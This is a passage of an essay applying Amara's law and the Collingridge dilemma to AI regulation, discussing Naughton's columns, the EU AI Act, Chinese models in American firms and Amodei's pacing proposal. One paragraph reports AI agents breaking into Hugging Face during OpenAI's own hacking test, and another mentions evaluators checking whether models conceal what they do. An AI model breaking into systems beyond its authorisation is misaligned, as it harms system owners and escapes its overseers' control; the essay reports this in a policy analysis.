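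### A law without dates

An invented example shows why Amara's law is so hard to test. Suppose people expect a technology's effect to grow by 10 units every year. The actual effect starts at 1 unit and doubles at regular intervals. Greenstein, in Digitopoly, accuses forecasters of ignoring this kind of compounding.

| Year | Expected effect | Actual effect, doubling every two years | Actual effect, doubling every year |
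|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 32 |
| 6 | 60 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 140 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 15 | 150 | 181 | 32,768 |

If the effect doubles every year, it overtakes the expectation just before year 6. If it doubles every two years, it does so between years 14 and 15, and if it doubles every four years, it takes more than 33 years. Amara's law is true in all three cases, so an investor who knew the law would still not know whether to wait six years or thirty-three.

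The investor also wouldn't know whether to wait at all. Another technology's effect might double every two years until it reaches 32 in year 10, then stop growing for good. Until then, its record would be identical to that of the technology that overtakes expectations four or five years later. In year 10 both would have delivered about a third of what people expected, and believers in Amara's law would advise waiting for both.

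The slower doubling agrees with Ridley's guess that people get a technology about right after 15 years, but only because of the numbers used in the example. Ridley's own account of the internet shows how much depends on the starting date. He counts from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which imagined a world of linked computers, and observes that the idea looked overrated 15 years later, when the dotcom bubble burst. By his rule, people should have been judging the internet about right by then, but at roughly that time the economist Paul Krugman predicted that its impact on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's.

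Naughton also changes the date he counts from. In 2008 he said the web was in its seventeenth year, counting from its launch, and in 2010 he said the same, counting from when it went mainstream. A two-year difference hardly matters compared with five centuries of printing, but the possible starting dates for AI are decades apart. AI is four years old if counted from ChatGPT, but around sixty if counted from the first rudimentary neural networks, which Ridley dates to the 1960s. By the earlier date, its long run ought to have begun some time ago.

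Naughton's phrase "at best" is a good test of Amara's law. The law predicts that people will overestimate the short run, but he underestimated what large language models would be able to do within four years. A defender of the law could reasonably reply in two ways. The first is that AI develops so fast that four years already count as the long run, as they nearly do in the last column of the table. The second is that the law should be judged by AI's effects rather than its abilities, and the 30 per cent rise in releases is far less than enthusiasts expected in 2023.

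Amara's law can be refuted only if somebody fixes the starting point, the measure and the dates beforehand. Ridley did something like this for self-driving cars. Soon after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, he wrote that he could "almost guarantee" a rash of reports in ten years' time that the cars had fallen short of the forecasts. He expected the cars to start appearing everywhere ten years after that. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, which suggests his timetable was too slow.

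## The Collingridge dilemma and the regulation of AI

Naughton does not seem to have mentioned Collingridge or his dilemma in any column or blog post, though he has written so many that he may have done so somewhere. Reading his argument about AI in Collingridge's terms is therefore an interpretation. It fits fairly well, because he has spent years asking who controls technology and why governments act so late.

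### Who controls the technology

Naughton himself failed to foresee the harms of social media. In his *Observer* column *How digital technologies went from being instruments for democracy*, he asked how social media had gone from empowering free speech to being "a cornerstone of authoritarian power". He called himself a "distressed, recovering techno-utopian". Like many engineers of his generation, he had expected the internet to be the most liberating technology since printing. He thought that once anyone who could type could publish to the world, editors would lose their hold on public debate, authoritarians would struggle, and a leader like Donald Trump would be unthinkable.

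The information problem is worse when regulators don't realize how little they know. Naughton and his fellow engineers knew a great deal about the internet and were confident about its effects. Legislators shared that confidence, and in 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230, which freed websites from most liability for what their users post. Facebook started eight years later and grew under that protection, which Congress has since found very hard to change.

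In January 2018 the *Economist* devoted a leading article and a briefing to bringing the technology giants under control. In *The 'techlash' goes mainstream*, Naughton (2018) asked, "what took them so long?" Collingridge would presumably answer that hardly anyone had a reason to restrain Facebook when it was small. By 2018 it had about two billion users, including the politicians who would have to restrain it.

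A month later, Naughton turned to AI in *Managing the future that's already here*, an *Observer* column that the Taipei Times (2018) reprinted. He complained that people were worrying about the wrong machines. People had been predicting superintelligent machines in 20 to 50 years, he wrote, ever since they first worried about them. He agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who worried about them no more than about overpopulation on Mars. A less intelligent but very powerful kind of AI was already everywhere, and "a handful of powerful corporations" controlled it. A conspiracy theorist, he wrote, might suspect somebody of encouraging the obsession with the far future to distract people from this.

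Naughton reasoned that if AI is as powerful as the companies say, people ought to examine how those companies use it and whether that is legal, ethical and good for society. They should also think about what happens when it reaches people "even worse than the folks who run the big tech corporations". Here he relied on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a new report by 26 experts. According to the report, hackers had always had to choose between attacking many targets crudely and attacking a few carefully, and automation would let them do both. The report also covered drone swarms, faked videos and propaganda tailored to its victims. Naughton was alarmed that most of these abilities already existed. He urged people to ask such questions and read the report, but proposed no particular law.

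The warning about automated hacking has held up better than the joke about Mars. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own test of their hacking skills, and no criminal had told them to do it. A legislator who followed Naughton's column in 2018 would have had rules for companies that misuse data and for criminals who misuse AI, but probably none for a break-in by AI agents during a developer's own test.

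Naughton has held to his main point about corporations. In another column, he told people who think they will never live among super-intelligent machines that they already do, because corporations are such machines. He was discussing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's fear of a machine that pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences, like the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. A company that pursues only profit behaves in much the same way. In November 2023, when the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, he again said the problem was the corporations that control AI.

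The comparison is good, but it also gives a reason for hope, which Naughton tends to neglect. Governments have centuries of practice at controlling corporations through taxes, competition law and the courts, but hardly any at controlling software that acts on its own.

### What the dilemma adds

Naughton's columns give reasons to distrust the companies that control AI. The Collingridge dilemma implies that delay benefits these companies, because they can avoid regulation by prolonging the debate until their products are too useful to restrict, even if they never win it.

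AI already shows signs of entrenchment. Fortune's *Our governments have sold AI out to Big Tech* (2025), an opinion piece, accuses the American, British and EU governments of rewriting rules for the big AI companies, reorganising national energy systems around them and spending billions of taxpayers' money on the infrastructure they ask for. One of its examples is a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states, but the Senate struck the ban from a bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, which shows the limits of the companies' power. Power stations and grid connections are stronger evidence of entrenchment, because a government that has built them for data centres has its own reasons to want the data centres to succeed.

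The information problem fits Naughton's case less well, because early rules may aim at the wrong harms. The EU's AI Act suffered from both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, and organised it around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The draft barely covered models that can be put to nearly any use, so legislators had to add rules for them while the bill was going through. According to The Observer, the EU then "finally succumbed to fierce lobbying by big tech" and delayed key parts of the act until 2027. The Commission also promised measures to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, partly by reducing the time they spend on compliance.

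Some critics conclude that early regulation is a mistake in principle. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) connects the dilemma with the precautionary principle, the belief that society should restrict an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. The article argues that scholars who hold this view rarely admit it and speak instead of "anticipatory governance" or "upstream governance". Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) start from a similar worry in *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Pethokoukis writes that innovation "always requires a leap of faith" and that the AI policy debate seems to be a guessing game on all sides.

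The criticism may be fair to some of Collingridge's readers, but it isn't fair to Collingridge. Proving in advance that a technology is harmless requires the foresight he thought people lacked, so his argument undermines the precautionary principle as much as it undermines confident promotion. He wanted decisions that people could easily reverse, which matters a good deal if innovation requires a leap of faith.

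Chesterman (2023), in a commentary published in Singapore, took the dilemma to mean that the question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them, not whether. He cited China, whose national AI plan set 2025 as the target both for major breakthroughs and for "the initial establishment of AI laws and regulations". Many observers were cynical about this, because lax treatment of personal data seemed to give Chinese companies an advantage. But in 2021 and 2022 China adopted laws whose principles closely resembled European ones. The Chinese example suggests that the right time to regulate differs from harm to harm, since a government can regulate the use of personal data years before it knows what to do about AI agents.

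### How hype and entrenchment combine

Amara's law makes both halves of the dilemma worse. While expectations are too high, legislators hear mostly about the effects that companies promise and critics dread, so they write rules for those. Then the technology disappoints people and seems to need no rules, even as hospitals, schools and payroll departments come to rely on it. By the time its long-run effects are obvious, the technology is already too entrenched to change easily, which is the power problem.

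In *Magical thinking and AI*, Naughton attacked Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, on the grounds that there is no point in asking questions about magic. Enthusiasts thought AI was the most important thing since the wheel, while pessimists expected smart machines to keep people as pets. He thought the people with the strongest convictions in both camps seemed to know the least. If he is right, legislators who listen to either camp will regulate a technology that does not exist.

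If both ideas are correct, the best time to regulate may be the dull period after a boom. By then people have seen some real effects, and the companies have less money and fewer admirers. But legislators are also likely to have lost interest. In the years after the dotcom crash, Google learned to make a fortune from data about its users, and most politicians paid no attention.

AI may never have such a dull period, however. In 2026 public alarm grew even as large companies lost patience with their AI assistants.

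Two disputes from late 2026 show how far the combined ideas help with actual decisions. Naughton is not the source of either application.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American models that people can also download.

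The warning about removal is a prediction that the technology will become entrenched, made while there is still time to prevent it. Britain's experience with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei supports this prediction. In July 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks. Although the networks were still new, it gave the companies until the end of 2027.

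Software is easier to replace than radio masts, though. A company that uses a model through a standard connection might switch to another in a few days. One that has retrained a model on its own records, tested it and built products around its quirks would have to redo much of that work, so the chairmen's estimate is plausible only for the second company. Another difficulty for the government is that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. It can forbid companies to use the copies, but it would have to find out who has them.

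Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options available supports only part of the chairmen's plan. A ban limited to sensitive work is easy to reverse if the danger proves imaginary, and new American models would give companies alternatives. But a broad ban imposed before those models were good enough would push companies towards the few American suppliers whose power worries Naughton, and those suppliers would gain whether or not the security risk was real. The dilemma has no bearing on how serious that risk is, so somebody has to examine the models to find out.

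Amara's law also applies to buyers. A company that chooses a model because it is cheap this year is probably not thinking much about how many of its systems will depend on it in ten years.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control of the overall pace. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

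The speed limit is the most original of these. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build successively better models. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

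In Collingridge's terms, the wait is a way to gain information before losing power. Suppose a company produces two much stronger models a year. The proposed law would require it to keep each model away from research on its successor for 60 to 90 days, which adds up to between a third and half of the year. Under Anthropic's present rule, the total would be 28 days. Researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, so progress would be delayed by less than these totals.

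The 90-day waiting period is only a partial answer to the information problem. It probably gives evaluators enough time to find out whether a model can break into computers or conceal what it is doing, if they know what to test for. But the model's effects on teenagers' friendships or the market for lawyers will appear only after many people have used it.

The proposal does fit Collingridge's remedy in one respect, since it would be easy to correct. If the 60-day wait turned out to be pointless, legislators could shorten it.

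David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to serve itself, Axios reported in December 2026. Naughton's readers have some reason to take the charge seriously, since he has warned for years about companies that shape the public account of themselves. Large companies can also afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, so investors apparently did not think the plan would hurt the company. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the law unlikely to pass.

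Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one in the proposed law. This may be because the company wants to burden its rivals, or because waiting longer alone would give them the lead. The law's definition of a "much stronger" model would distinguish between these explanations. If the law compares each model with the best in the world, the wait will mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. If it compares each model with the same company's previous one, the wait will also slow the companies trying to catch up, and Sacks will have a better case.

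The political scientist Dave Karpf had already criticised Amodei from nearly the opposite direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first pacing essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and wrote that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators at Anthropic to the officials who supervise banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

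Karpf's objection is closer to Naughton's position than Sacks's is, and more useful, because it is a reason to give the rules legal force, whereas Sacks's is a reason to reject them. Amodei partly answers Karpf in his second essay by calling for legislation, but until Congress acts, Anthropic can drop its 14-day rule whenever it likes. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the dilemma because a waiting period is useful only if somebody is prepared to act on bad news.

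### Too early, too late and adjustable

Companies can easily abuse the dilemma as an excuse for delay. They can say that nobody knows enough to regulate yet, and keep saying so until regulation has become impractical. Birchtree's *It's always too soon…or too late* quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who found this "neat rhetorical trick" in articles by two technology commentators, Steven Sinofsky and Ben Thompson. Both said it was too early to regulate AI, and both had also described how hard it is to make good privacy rules once an industry is established. Heer pointed out that some of the companies building AI were already among the most valuable in the world.

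Heer is right that ignorance cannot justify waiting unless waiting also does little harm, and the power problem implies otherwise. People who say it is too early to regulate AI should be able to say what evidence would justify regulation and when they expect to have it. If they can't, they are arguing against regulation altogether.

People can also exaggerate how fixed an old technology is. Governments got rid of leaded petrol, but it took almost a century. American drivers could buy it from 1923, doctors were warning about it within two years, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Governments acted much faster on the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They agreed to restrict them in 1987, only 13 years after chemists identified the danger, partly because the gases were made by a few companies that could sell substitutes. Neither case refutes Collingridge, who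 never said that late control was impossible, but they show that entrenchment depends more on who profits and what alternatives exist than on a technology's age. The petrol case also shows that early knowledge achieves little against a determined industry, which supports Naughton.

Users can resist changes to AI even when a company can make them easily. AI that runs on a company's own computers should be among the easiest technologies to change, since the company can alter it for every user overnight. But when OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o in little more than a year. The protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

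Many scholars would soften the dilemma with rules that change as knowledge improves. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, recommend humility and continuous learning. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes "experimental governance" in *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, with developers, officials and others affected by a technology working together from the start. It also points out that early in a technology's life, the consequences may be unknown to everyone, or known only to the people developing it. Where the developers do know something, access to that information will help more than better forecasting. This applies to the technical questions that Naughton recommended after the Hugging Face break-in, most of which outsiders could not answer without OpenAI's records.

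Some lawyers would rely on the courts instead, which can apply old principles to new cases without new legislation. Judges know what harm has occurred, but they have to wait for it to occur. A court can also make a company pay for damage more easily than it can undo a society's dependence on a technology.

Lobbyists can get adjustable rules changed too, as the delay to the EU's AI Act suggests. Experimental governance also brings officials into constant contact with companies that know more than they do and may later offer them jobs. It would help to decide in advance what happens if nobody can agree on a change. If a waiting period lapses after two years unless legislators renew it, a company that opposes it only has to delay the renewal. Keeping it in force until evaluators publish evidence that it is unnecessary would instead give the company a reason to provide that evidence.
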